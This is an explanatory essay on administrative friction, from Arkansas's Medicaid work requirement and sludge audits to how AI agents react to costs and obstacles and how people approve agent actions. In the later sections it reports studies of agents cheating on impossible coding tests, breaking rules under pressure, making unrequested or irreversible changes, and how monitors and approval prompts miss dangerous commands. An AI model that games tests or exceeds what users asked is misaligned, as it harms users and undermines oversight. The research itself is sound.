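From June 2018, Arkansas required some adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. The rule applied first to people aged 30 to 49. The state exempted many of them using its own records, but the rest had to report their hours or their exemption every month. Until December they could report only through a website, which closed each night from 9 pm to 7 am. Anyone who missed three months lost their health insurance for the rest of the year.

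More than 18,000 people lost coverage under Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement before the end of 2018, and a federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019. In *Medicaid Work Requirements: Results from the First Year in Arkansas*, Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (2019) surveyed low-income adults and compared the affected age group with other ages and with people in other states. In the affected group, the share without insurance rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018. The researchers detected no significant change in employment, either then or in a follow-up survey the next year, although a survey of this size could miss a small effect.

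The survey suggests one reason employment didn't rise: more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the policy, calculated that nearly one in four people subject to the rule lost coverage. Even if the remaining 5% or less all lost coverage, at least about four in five of those who lost it would have met the requirement or qualified for an exemption. This estimate is rough because it combines a survey with the state's records, and some people may have left for other insurance.

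At that ratio, the policy removed at least four qualified people for each unqualified one. That is defensible as a check on eligibility only if covering one unqualified person is at least four times as bad as cutting off one qualified person. The surveys also found no sign that the policy got people into work, which would have been another reason to support it.

Congress has nevertheless adopted a similar requirement for most of the country. Under a law signed in July 2025, many adults aged 19 to 64 in states that expanded Medicaid must show 80 hours a month of work or other approved activity to qualify for the programme. States have to start by 1 January 2027, unless the federal government gives them more time. The Congressional Budget Office expects the requirement to leave about 5 million more people uninsured in 2034.

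The new law could do less harm than Arkansas's policy, which required a report every month. States must check existing members at least every six months and must use data they already hold where possible. How many qualified people lose coverage will depend heavily on how good those data are. A payroll database may cover a supermarket employee well but miss someone who cleans houses for cash.

### Why a small burden can do so much harm

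About a third of the people subject to the Arkansas policy told Sommers and colleagues that they had heard nothing about it. Reporting took only a few minutes on a website, but these people couldn't have done it, however much they wanted to keep their health insurance, because they didn't know they had to.

People also put off tasks whose benefit comes later, and overestimate how likely they are to do them. In *Everyone Believes in Redemption* (2014), Joshua Tasoff and Robert Letzler offered people a rebate if they mailed in a form within 30 days. Participants thought they had about an 80% chance of doing so, but only 31% did. Reminders made no difference, and neither did telling them how few people in earlier groups had succeeded. When the researchers removed the need to print and sign a page, the share who claimed the rebate rose to about 54%. This optimism benefits companies that offer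 rebates or free trials, because customers count on a refund or cancellation that many never complete.

Small losses at each step also add up. If a process has six steps and 95% of the people who reach each step complete it, only about 74% finish the process. An official who examined one step would see a 5% loss and might reasonably think it acceptable.

The damage also depends on what happens when someone fails to complete a step. A ten-minute form does little harm if missing it delays a library card by a week, but a great deal if missing it ends a diabetic's insurance. In Sommers's follow-up survey, more than half of the people who had lost Medicaid said they had delayed care because of the cost.

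Burdens like these fall hardest on people who are short of time, money or health. An office worker can fill in a form at their desk, while a cook on changing shifts may have to do it on a phone after midnight. Missing one payment or appointment can create more paperwork, which a person with savings could avoid. Illness can make the task harder when the person most needs the result. For example, someone with severe depression may have to document it to keep their treatment. In *Human Capital and Administrative Burden* (2020), Julian Christensen and colleagues argue that scarcity, poor health and ageing all reduce people's mental capacity to deal with such demands.

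### How a sludge audit measures a burden

A sludge audit is a systematic check of what a process demands of the people who use it. OECD's *Fixing frictions* describes such audits as a way to identify, quantify and prevent sludge, and sets out good practice principles based on ten case studies from around the world. Auditors can begin by going through the process as a user would. At each step they record the time, the waiting, the documents required and the share of people who stop. The results fit into a simple sum:

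yearly burden = applicants × hours each × value of an hour + entitled people who give up × value of what they lose

In an invented example, 50,000 people a year apply for a $1,000 grant using a form that takes 90 minutes. At $20 an hour, the time they spend on it is worth $1.5 million. Another 4,000 people who qualify give up, losing $4 million in grants between them. The agency could remove every question it can answer from its own records.

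| | Time spent on the form | Grants lost by people who give up | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long form | $1.5 million | $4 million | $5.5 million |
| Short form | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |

Most of the improvement comes from the 2,500 people who no longer give up. An audit that measured only time would miss this. The US government's count of federal paperwork, 9.78 billion hours in 2015, has the same limitation. The agency has to pay out $2.5 million more in grants, so the short form looks like a loss in its own accounts. This is a good reason to have someone outside the agency's budget office do the audit.

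Measuring the burden a form imposes doesn't show that it is sludge, because the questions may serve a purpose. Auditors also need to know what would go wrong without each question. They could test this by dropping a question for a random group and checking for false claims. The burden on people who give up is harder to measure than the burden on those who finish, and psychological burdens are harder still. In *Measuring Administrative Friction*, Atzori (2025) argues that existing definitions and audit models are too vague and difficult to apply, and proposes a more precise framework based on transaction costs. Better categories would make audits easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give an hour of stress.

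### Telling sludge from useful friction

*Sludge and transaction costs* lists valid reasons for friction, including self-control, privacy, security and preventing improper claims. Because a company can cite one of these for almost any step, a designer or regulator needs some tests:

- **Who gains?** A step deserves suspicion if the organisation profits when people fail to complete it. A delay before a gun purchase gives the shop no such profit.
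- **Would people accept it if they knew the real reason?** "We ask you to type the name because people delete the wrong project" is easy to say openly. "We added three pages because many of you will give up" isn't.
- **Is leaving as easy as joining?** If a company accepts one click as proof that someone wants to pay, it should accept one click as proof that they want to stop.
- **Has anyone measured it?** An organisation that defends a step should know how many people it stops and what happens to them.

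None of these tests is enough alone. A pharmacy makes money from selling a drug, but can still have a good reason to ask about allergies. The symmetry test has exceptions, since closing a bank account may justify an identity check that unsubscribing from a newsletter doesn't. A company could also pass that test by making it harder to join. If the tests give different results, the measurement should count most, because it can show whether the step does more good than harm under the net-gain rule.

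A single "save" offer is a hard case. When a customer tries to cancel, a page appears that offers them, say, half price for six months. The FTC proposed restricting such offers in 2023, but left that restriction out of the rule it adopted in 2024. The law firm article *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026), on Mondaq, suggests that businesses comment on these offers, so their status under any new rule is open.

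When a company shows a cancelling customer a page offering a lower price, it gains if the customer stays. That is a reason for suspicion, but a customer who wanted a lower price gains too. Most people would probably accept the company's reason for showing the page if the company stated it openly. The page adds a click, so leaving may take slightly longer than joining, though many companies also show offers during sign-up.

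The company could settle much of the remaining doubt by showing the page to a random half of the customers who try to cancel, then checking three months later who is still paying. The offer helped the additional customers who stayed if they are using the service at the lower price, but the page trapped them if many are paying full price for something they never open. A single offer with an equally prominent "Cancel now" button should be acceptable unless the results show otherwise. Four pages of offers would be much harder to defend, because someone who has declined a discount has already confirmed that they want to cancel.

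### AI assistants that do the paperwork

Thaler and Sunstein propose removing some sludge by sending people completed tax returns that they can file with one click. They also hope for "choice engines", online tools that use published data to help people compare options. An AI assistant could in principle go further by filling in a form, waiting on hold or cancelling a subscription for its user.

There is little good evidence yet that AI assistants reduce sludge, and companies' claims are a poor guide. DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer and offered help with tasks such as cancelling subscriptions. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 to settle. Researchers could get better evidence from a trial like the one in Pennsylvania, in which staff helped people apply for food assistance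 by phone. They could give a random group an AI assistant instead, then count how many people receive the benefit and how many applications contain errors. Errors matter because the applicant, not the software company, may have to repay money or answer an accusation of fraud.

Even a reliable assistant would help people more with meeting a programme's requirements than with finding out about them. In Arkansas, it could have filed monthly reports for people who asked it to, but it could have done so for people who didn't know about the policy only if it also monitored their post. People without a computer, a stable phone number or spare money are also less likely to have a capable assistant. Prefilled forms and automatic checks avoid these problems because they work even when people do nothing.

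AI could make a large difference to health insurance appeals. KFF, a health research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed 44% of the denials that were appealed. Appeals take a lot of work to write, and several services now use AI to draft them. The success rate would probably fall if many more people appealed, because those who appeal today may have the strongest cases. Insurers could also respond by automating their replies or demanding more documents, which would put the burden back on patients.

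Companies can also try to block the assistants. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon argued that the software entered its site without permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser, while Perplexity argued that an assistant should have the same rights as the person it works for. The dispute is about buying, and a shop can have legitimate concerns about the security of customers' accounts. But a company that can exclude every assistant could also exclude one trying to cancel a subscription. Regulators could extend the symmetry test so that a company that lets a customer's assistant sign up must also let it cancel.

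## How AI agents respond to costs, delays and obstacles

An AI assistant that cancels a subscription for its user meets the same pages, warnings and offers that the user would have met. Designers who add friction for good reasons may hope that it will restrain an AI agent as it restrains a person. That hope rests on one or more of these premises:

- The agent's choices respond to the cost of acting.
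- More time before acting leads to better judgement.
- The agent treats an obstacle as a reason to reconsider.
- The agent takes friction as a sign that the stakes are high.

Few designs need all of them. A charge for each search can work on an agent that never reconsiders anything, as long as its choices respond to cost. Some friction needs none of them, because it changes the behaviour of the person who runs the agent. If a software project keeps a $20 deposit for every worthless bug report, the agent's owner loses the money and has a reason to restrict the agent.

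### Making a cost count

A form with forty fields puts people off because filling it in is tedious. An agent feels no tedium, so the fortieth field deters it no more than the first. Extra steps use computing time that somebody pays for, but this cost affects the model's next tool call only if someone accounts for it in the agent's instructions, in a budget that the surrounding program enforces, or in training.

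Instructions can state a price for using a tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives a model 500 questions to answer and an imaginary budget of $10,000, and varies the price of a web search from nothing to $10,000. At $10 the model can afford two searches per question, at $50 a search for only two questions in five, and at $10,000 one search in total. One version of the prompt states how many searches remain, while another leaves the model to work it out. Comparing the two helps show whether a model overspends because it gives the cost too little weight or because it gets the arithmetic wrong.

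A budget restrains an agent only if the agent would otherwise exceed it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made 13.77 searches on average with a budget of 30, and 14.24 with a budget of 100. The paper treats this as a failure to use the extra searches, since accuracy hardly changed either. It also means that a cap of 30 does very little to limit an agent that usually stops at about 14. According to *AllocBench* (2026), the same research found that agents used their searches more efficiently when the prompt kept track of the remaining budget.

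Agents are also poor at judging how much of their budget they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict at each step how much more of their budget the task would take, and to raise an alert if they were unlikely to finish. Agents that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at these predictions, with a correlation of about 0.35. *AllocBench* also found that even the leading models were too optimistic. An agent that wrongly expects to finish soon has little reason to economise, but *BAGEN* found that training can improve agents' awareness of their budget.

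A program can also enforce a budget without changing the model. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a planner that estimates whether further tool calls are likely to achieve the agent's goal and keeps spending within the limit. The planner can work even if the model ignores prices, so its success is not evidence that the model responds to them.

A penalty during training can teach an agent to make fewer tool calls, but a crude one may have side effects. Suppose a developer gives an agent 1 point for completing a task and subtracts 0.02 points for each tool call. An extra call is then worth making only if it raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points. This discourages pointless searches, but also checks whose benefits the score doesn't measure. If looking for a backup before deleting a file never affects whether the task counts as complete,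 training will tend to eliminate that check. To preserve it, the developer would have to reward it or exempt it from the penalty.

Models can respond very differently to the same stated penalty. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), eight models played a game of choosing one of several baskets of prizes. The contents started out hidden, and a model lost 2 points each time it revealed how many prizes of one kind a basket held. Choosing at random without revealing anything earns 150 points on average, and ideal play earns about 184.

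People earned about 161 points, roughly the same as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which earned 163 each. The charge for revealing information did not deter GPT-4o mini, which spent so many points on it that it earned only 143, less than random choice. GPT-3.5 Turbo earned 147 and revealed too little, usually choosing without revealing anything, though the charge may not have been the reason. All eight models are old by now, and the newest, o3-mini, came out in early 2025.

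### Putting a price on delay

Di Gioia (2026), in *Cognitive Friction*, proposes a rule that makes delay count at every step. Before each tool call, a program estimates how much the call would reduce the agent's uncertainty, then subtracts what the call would cost:

net value of a call = expected fall in uncertainty − a × [w × (current load + load the call adds) + b × (time already passed + time the call takes)]

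Load means congestion on the network. The weights w and b determine how much congestion and delay matter, and a converts both into the units of uncertainty. The agent makes the call with the highest net value and stops when no call has a positive net value.

Di Gioia tested the rule mainly in simulations. In one, a program has to work out which of five deadly conditions a patient has. A blood test takes 5 units of time and an MRI scan takes 45. With a at 0.01 and b at 0.5, this time lowers the value of the blood test by 0.025 and the value of the scan by 0.225. To be the better choice, the scan has to reduce uncertainty by at least 0.2 more than the blood test, plus enough to offset the extra load it adds. Across 200 simulated runs, the program using the rule always began with the blood test, while one that ignored costs always began with the scan.

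| Program | Time taken | Patient's condition at the end (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores costs | 114.5 | 56.8 |
| Ignores costs, but stops at a set level of uncertainty | 102.6 | 60.2 |
| Prices delay and congestion | 14.5 | 93.0 |

All three programs always reached the right diagnosis. Most of the improvement came from choosing quicker tests, since a stopping rule alone added less than four points. But a rule that penalises time was bound to do well in this simulation, because Di Gioia set it up so that any program could find the answer with enough tests and the patient's condition depended only on the time taken.

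None of those programs used a language model. The demonstration that used one, GPT-4.1, was very small, with 60 questions about 25 short documents on invented countries, people and facts. The model earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 1 each time it looked something up.

| Rule | Questions looked up | Correct answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look anything up | 0% | 0% | −10.00 |
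| Always look it up | 100% | 82% | +5.33 |
| Look it up if the net value is positive | 63% | 50% | +2.20 |

Pricing the lookups saved 0.37 points per question on lookups, but lost much more than that in correct answers. One likely reason is the way the program estimated uncertainty. It asked GPT-4.1 the same question five times and measured how much the answers varied, so a model that gave the same wrong answer each time would look certain. The saving was also only partly real, because the program had to retrieve the documents to estimate whether retrieving them was worthwhile. Di Gioia presents the demonstration only as a sign that the rule can run with a real model. The rule clearly describes how delay could influence an agent, but there is little evidence so far that it improves what a language model does.

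### Whether more thinking improves judgement

Waiting overnight can help a person because anger fades. When a program makes an AI agent wait overnight before running a command, the wait helps only if new information arrives or a person uses the time to step in. The model does no work during the wait, and otherwise it receives the same text in the morning as it did before.

For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to time for thought is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons in text before it acts. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether raising it helps agents recognise when they should do nothing. They gave coding agents 200 real bug reports for code that already contained the correct fix, so the right response was to leave the program alone, though agents could still edit tests and documentation. Across five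 models, agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 mini from the lowest of four levels to the highest increased correct abstention from 61.5% to 65.8%. The share rose slightly at each level, but the trend was not statistically significant. With only four levels it could not have been, because even a perfect ranking gives a p-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A better reason to doubt the effect is its small size. The paper's main results give 60.5% for what appears to be the same model at the highest effort, so rerunning the test may change the figure as much as extra reasoning does.

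The instructions made much more difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the program alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

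Requiring an agent to reproduce a bug before fixing it resembles the steps that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. On its own, this requirement had no effect on one model and made the other perform worse. It helped only when the instructions also said that changing nothing was a valid result. Some agents confirmed that the bug was gone and still edited the program. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because most training tasks for coding agents require a change to the code.

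Making the check harder also led to more unnecessary edits. When the researchers removed the project's history and left agents to install the software they needed for testing, the rate at which agents correctly made no edit fell from 65% to 50% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. A designer who wants careful agents should put friction on the edit and make the check easy, for example by providing a test that runs with one command.

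An agent told that it may do nothing may also do nothing when it should act. The researchers tested this with 150 cases in which an earlier fix was faulty and the bug remained. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code unchanged in 77.3% of these cases when given only the bug report, and in 93.6% when also given the option to change nothing. It rarely fixed these bugs either way, succeeding in 5.3% of cases without the option and 2.9% with it. Per 100 cases of each kind, the option therefore prevented 28 unnecessary edits and lost two or three fixes. But a missed bug can do more harm than a needless edit, especially if the team closes the report because the agent changed nothing.

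An option to stop may be most valuable when the task is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) consists of coding tasks altered so that an agent can pass the tests only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more, which is another reason not to expect more capable models to show more restraint. If the only results are pass and fail, an honest agent gets the same score as an incompetent one. Letting the agent report that the task can't be done gives it an honest way to finish. A team that adds this option should also include difficult but possible tasks, to see how often the agent gives up on those too.

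### What agents do when an obstacle appears

A person who meets an unexpected difficulty may ask whether the task is still worth doing. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents whose tools had become hard to identify. Each agent had to complete five tasks in a row, such as finding a corrupted log file, with 28 commands and up to 100 actions per task. The commands normally had descriptive names, but in the scrambled version the names were meaningless codes, and the agent had to find out what each command did by trying it.

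Across 15 models, scrambling the names cut the share of runs in which an agent completed all five tasks from 93% to 32%. The agents that succeeded kept going despite the difficulty, taking three to five times as many actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rose from 25 to 81, and that of Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from about 27 to 130. These averages leave out every agent that gave up.

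Much of the extra work was also unavoidable. Toh and colleagues calculate that an agent could learn what every command does and finish the first task in 48 actions, then finish the other four tasks in five actions each, for a total of 68. By that standard, Gemini's 81 actions were reasonably efficient, and trying out unfamiliar commands wasn't a sign of stubbornness.

Models differed greatly in how they failed. Every agent had a command for ending the run early, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in all their failed runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash instead continued until it ran out of actions in all of its failed runs, as did Claude Sonnet 5 in 97.5% of its failed runs. A designer who adds an obstacle therefore has to test the particular model to predict whether the agent will quit or use up its actions.

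More reasoning effort helped with these tasks, unlike with the bug reports. In a harder version, where a quarter of the commands swapped codes after each task, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of its runs at low effort and 90% at high effort. All its failures at low effort came from ending the run early, so the extra reasoning made it more persistent, whereas a designer who adds a pause for reconsideration wants less persistence.

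The extra reasoning did not lead agents to the shortcut in this version. If, for example, the code that used to list files now tests the network, an agent can try the code that used to test the network, and repeat this step until it finds the command that lists files. This takes about four extra actions per task on average, but at high effort Gemini used about 24 and Claude Sonnet 5 about 32. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because nobody had told them how the codes moved, and the shortcut is only certain to work for an agent that has already identified every command, which neither had done.

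The experiment shows that some agents will keep searching when they lack information. It can't show whether they would respect deliberate friction, because Toh and colleagues disguised the tools but didn't charge for them or block them, and gave the agent no sign that anyone wanted it to slow down. In a further version, 15% of valid actions failed at random with a timeout message. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated 72% of the failed actions, which was sensible because the failures were random and didn't count towards its limit. An agent would probably also retry immediately if a deliberate pause looked like a timeout. Designers should therefore state in the message that the delay is intentional and explain what the agent should do in the meantime.

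Agents also sometimes break rules that keep them from reaching their goal, as Jiang, Luo and Tang found with older models in *Agentic Pressure* (2026).

But users sometimes need an agent to persist. One test in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) asks an agent to cancel a subscription on a page where the confirmation button is labelled "Yes, I am cold-blooded". The instructions allow the agent to stop if it is stuck or doesn't want to continue, but stopping at this button would fail the user. Stopping may protect the user when the button is labelled "Delete the only backup". If agents generally stopped at obstacles, companies could obstruct them more easily with sludge, so the decision to stop has to depend more on the content of an obstacle than on its presence.

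### Testing whether friction signals high stakes

A heavy confirmation procedure works as a signal only if it makes the agent more careful. The nearest evidence is on how agents respond to the stakes themselves. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a tool might leave out information they needed, for instance by cutting a list short. For 13 agents, it compared an irreversible action with a reversible one. In one version of the task, four agents were 21 to 44 percentage points more likely to act when the action was reversible, and in another, three were 29 to 38 points more likely. Some agents, but far from all, therefore seem to hold back when they can't undo an action.

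Agents did not always stop in time, even when they had the relevant information. In one version, Qwen3.5-27B sometimes made an irreversible cancellation even though another item also matched the request. In 63% of those cases, its final message mentioned the other match, but the cancellation had already gone through.

Those comparisons changed the action and not the amount of procedure around it, so they leave open whether friction itself makes agents more careful. A direct test would vary the two separately. Researchers could ask an agent to clear out an old project folder, which in half of the trials has a backup and in the other half is the only copy. The agent could find out which by looking. The delete command would come in one of these versions, chosen at random:

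- It runs immediately.
- It requires six neutral steps, such as entering a code and repeating the folder's name.
- It requires one step, with a message that deletion is permanent if there is no backup.

The researchers would record whether the agent looks for a backup before deleting anything and whether it then holds back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) has suitable scoring rules. When a requested action is irreversible and could have serious consequences, an agent counts as holding back if it declines, asks for confirmation, or does only the safe part of the work.

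If the six neutral steps make the agent look for a backup more often, it is treating extra steps as a sign that more is at stake. If only the message has that effect, designers can drop the steps and keep the message. The folders with backups are just as important, because an agent that also refuses to delete those is reacting to the procedure and not to whether a backup exists. Repeating the test fifty times in one session would also show whether agents develop something like habituation, since earlier confirmations may remain in the text the model reads.

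### Cues that agents follow too readily

Even if agents respond to friction as a cue, they may respond to other cues as strongly. Half of the rounds in Cherep and colleagues' game began with the offer of a default basket, which had the most prizes but was not always the most valuable, because some prizes were worth more. With the default on offer, people's earnings rose from about 161 points to 175. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku each averaged exactly 179.54, which suggests that they accepted every default without paying to look at anything. They did well because the researchers had chosen a good default. If a seller chose the default for its own profit, accepting it without looking could be expensive.

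*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents on a simulated supermarket website. The agents were based on six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. For some agents, one of the products was preselected, and for others, one was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product the nudge favoured, so agents that ignored it would choose the favoured product about half the time.

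| | Chose the favoured product, no reasoning | Chose the favoured product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Preselecting a product adds very little friction, since choosing the other one takes only an extra click. Agents nearly always kept the preselected product, although a click takes them almost no effort. This may be because the choice hardly mattered, as the user had asked for help with a meal for friends and expressed no preference between, say, two kinds of tomatoes. The default might have had less influence if the user had asked for the cheapest product.

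More reasoning made the agents less influenced by the preselected product, mainly among the larger models, and slightly more influenced by the label, mainly among the smaller ones. The label gives a reason to choose the product, and a model that reasons more has more opportunity to use it. Relying on the label is sensible if it is true, but the agents had no evidence for it beyond the shop's claim. All three companies have since released newer models, so the percentages may be out of date.

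Sellers may also be adapting to AI shoppers, whether or not they mean to. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) analysed over six million product listings on Etsy. They had one AI model decide whether to select or pass over each product, then trained another to predict those decisions with and without the text of the listing. They measured the machine-usable information in the text by how much it improved the predictions. After ChatGPT's release, this information increased by 0.143 bits, more than 40% of the largest increase possible. A study with human participants found little or no change in the information people got from the listings.

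This result suggests that text on a website can change in ways that affect an agent's choices without its user noticing. It doesn't mean that the listings became better at persuading AI models to buy, because a text that makes rejection easier to predict also scores higher. The sellers' intentions can't be determined from the data either, and some may simply have copied listings that sold well.

A rule that an agent should slow down before a risky action is safer in the agent's instructions, which a website can't edit, than in the page's appearance or number of steps. If agents were less cautious when a page had a single button and the words "easy to undo", a seller could add both to a purchase that is hard to reverse. It is also safer to have the agent verify the facts elsewhere, for example by checking whether a backup exists before it deletes a folder.

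## People approving an AI agent's actions

Designers who don't trust an agent to look for a backup before deleting a folder can add a permission prompt, which requires a person to approve the command first. The prompt delays the agent and requires the person's attention every time, but it protects the user only while the person reads the requests and recognises bad ones.

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users can face hundreds of these decisions a day, and they tend to develop approval fatigue, paying less and less attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both consider this a core weakness of confirmation prompts.

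Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even users who read the prompts carefully could approve this many. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who read every prompt and rejected only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9%. To find out whether people read the prompts, researchers have to show them commands they should reject.

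### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

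Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. The check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's systems. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that the check allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

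| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person and the check together would have caught 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the check alone and 13.6% for a person alone.

People caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

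Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation probably explains the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

Repetition during the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have recognised the command as dangerous, and others may already have been in the habit of approving prompts in their own work. Reducing the number of prompts would probably not have been enough to make them good reviewers.

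### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default on several of its plans, so it had an interest in the result. The setting probably also made people look less careful than they are, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and, like participants in laboratory studies of browser warnings, may have felt safe. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About 70% of those who answered the questions on oversight said they watched an agent more closely when the work was important or risky.

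It is also unclear how well the testers could read code. A post by the programmer Simon Willison, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), shows that Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in a chart caption. Someone who doesn't know what a command does can read it carefully and still approve it.

People also have an advantage over an automated check that the study left out, because they know what they meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the company's employees wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

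In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's recorded history. The user would know what they had meant, but a tester on an artificial project has no such intentions to compare the command with. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

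In the March test, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, so it does not catch dangerous commands simply by blocking nearly everything. After a block, the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used an AI model to check them for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The model detected such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

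The flagging could also make one mode look safer when both are equally safe. Suppose that each mode has 10,000 sessions, that 6 of them contain serious harm, and that the safety systems flag all 6. If the systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions in total, serious harm will appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions.

Willison accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, because that limit doesn't depend on a person or a model detecting a dangerous action.

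### Users who switch the prompts off

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules are very broad, such as those that allow any Python program, which can do almost anything.

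These figures are good evidence that users remove friction when there is too much of it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Adding prompts can therefore reduce protection. If prompts catch 13.6% of dangerous commands where they appear, and a quarter of sessions have no prompts, they catch about 10% overall, assuming all sessions are equally risky.

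Switching off approval prompts can be reasonable. Some people run the agent in an isolated environment, where they may have little to lose, and others watch it as it works. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes Anthropic usage data in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

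People watching an agent work can still miss things on the screen. In the user study in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, supervising an agent made people less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. However, they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page, and several missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

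*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval prompt hadn't given enough information to judge the action; some reports involved both. Because the reports cover only cases where harm occurred, they don't show how often letting actions run without approval leads to harm.

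### Asking about fewer actions

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited, and argues that a system that asks a person to approve more actions can be less safe. In Anthropic's figures, testers caught 17% of dangerous actions early in a session and 5% late in a session. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. If the program asks about all 1,000, the person catches 5% of the dangerous ones. If it asks only about the 50 that look riskiest, the person catches 17% of the dangerous ones among those 50.

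| The program asks about | Dangerous actions shown | Share caught | Number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| The 50 riskiest | 8 | 17% | 1.4 |
| The 50 riskiest, described clearly | 8 | 60% | 4.8 |

The selection doesn't have to be very accurate to be worthwhile. With these rates, people would catch as many dangerous actions with the 50 prompts as with the 1,000, provided the 50 included at least 3 of the 10. But most of the dangerous actions still get through in the second row, so the larger improvement has to come from better prompts.

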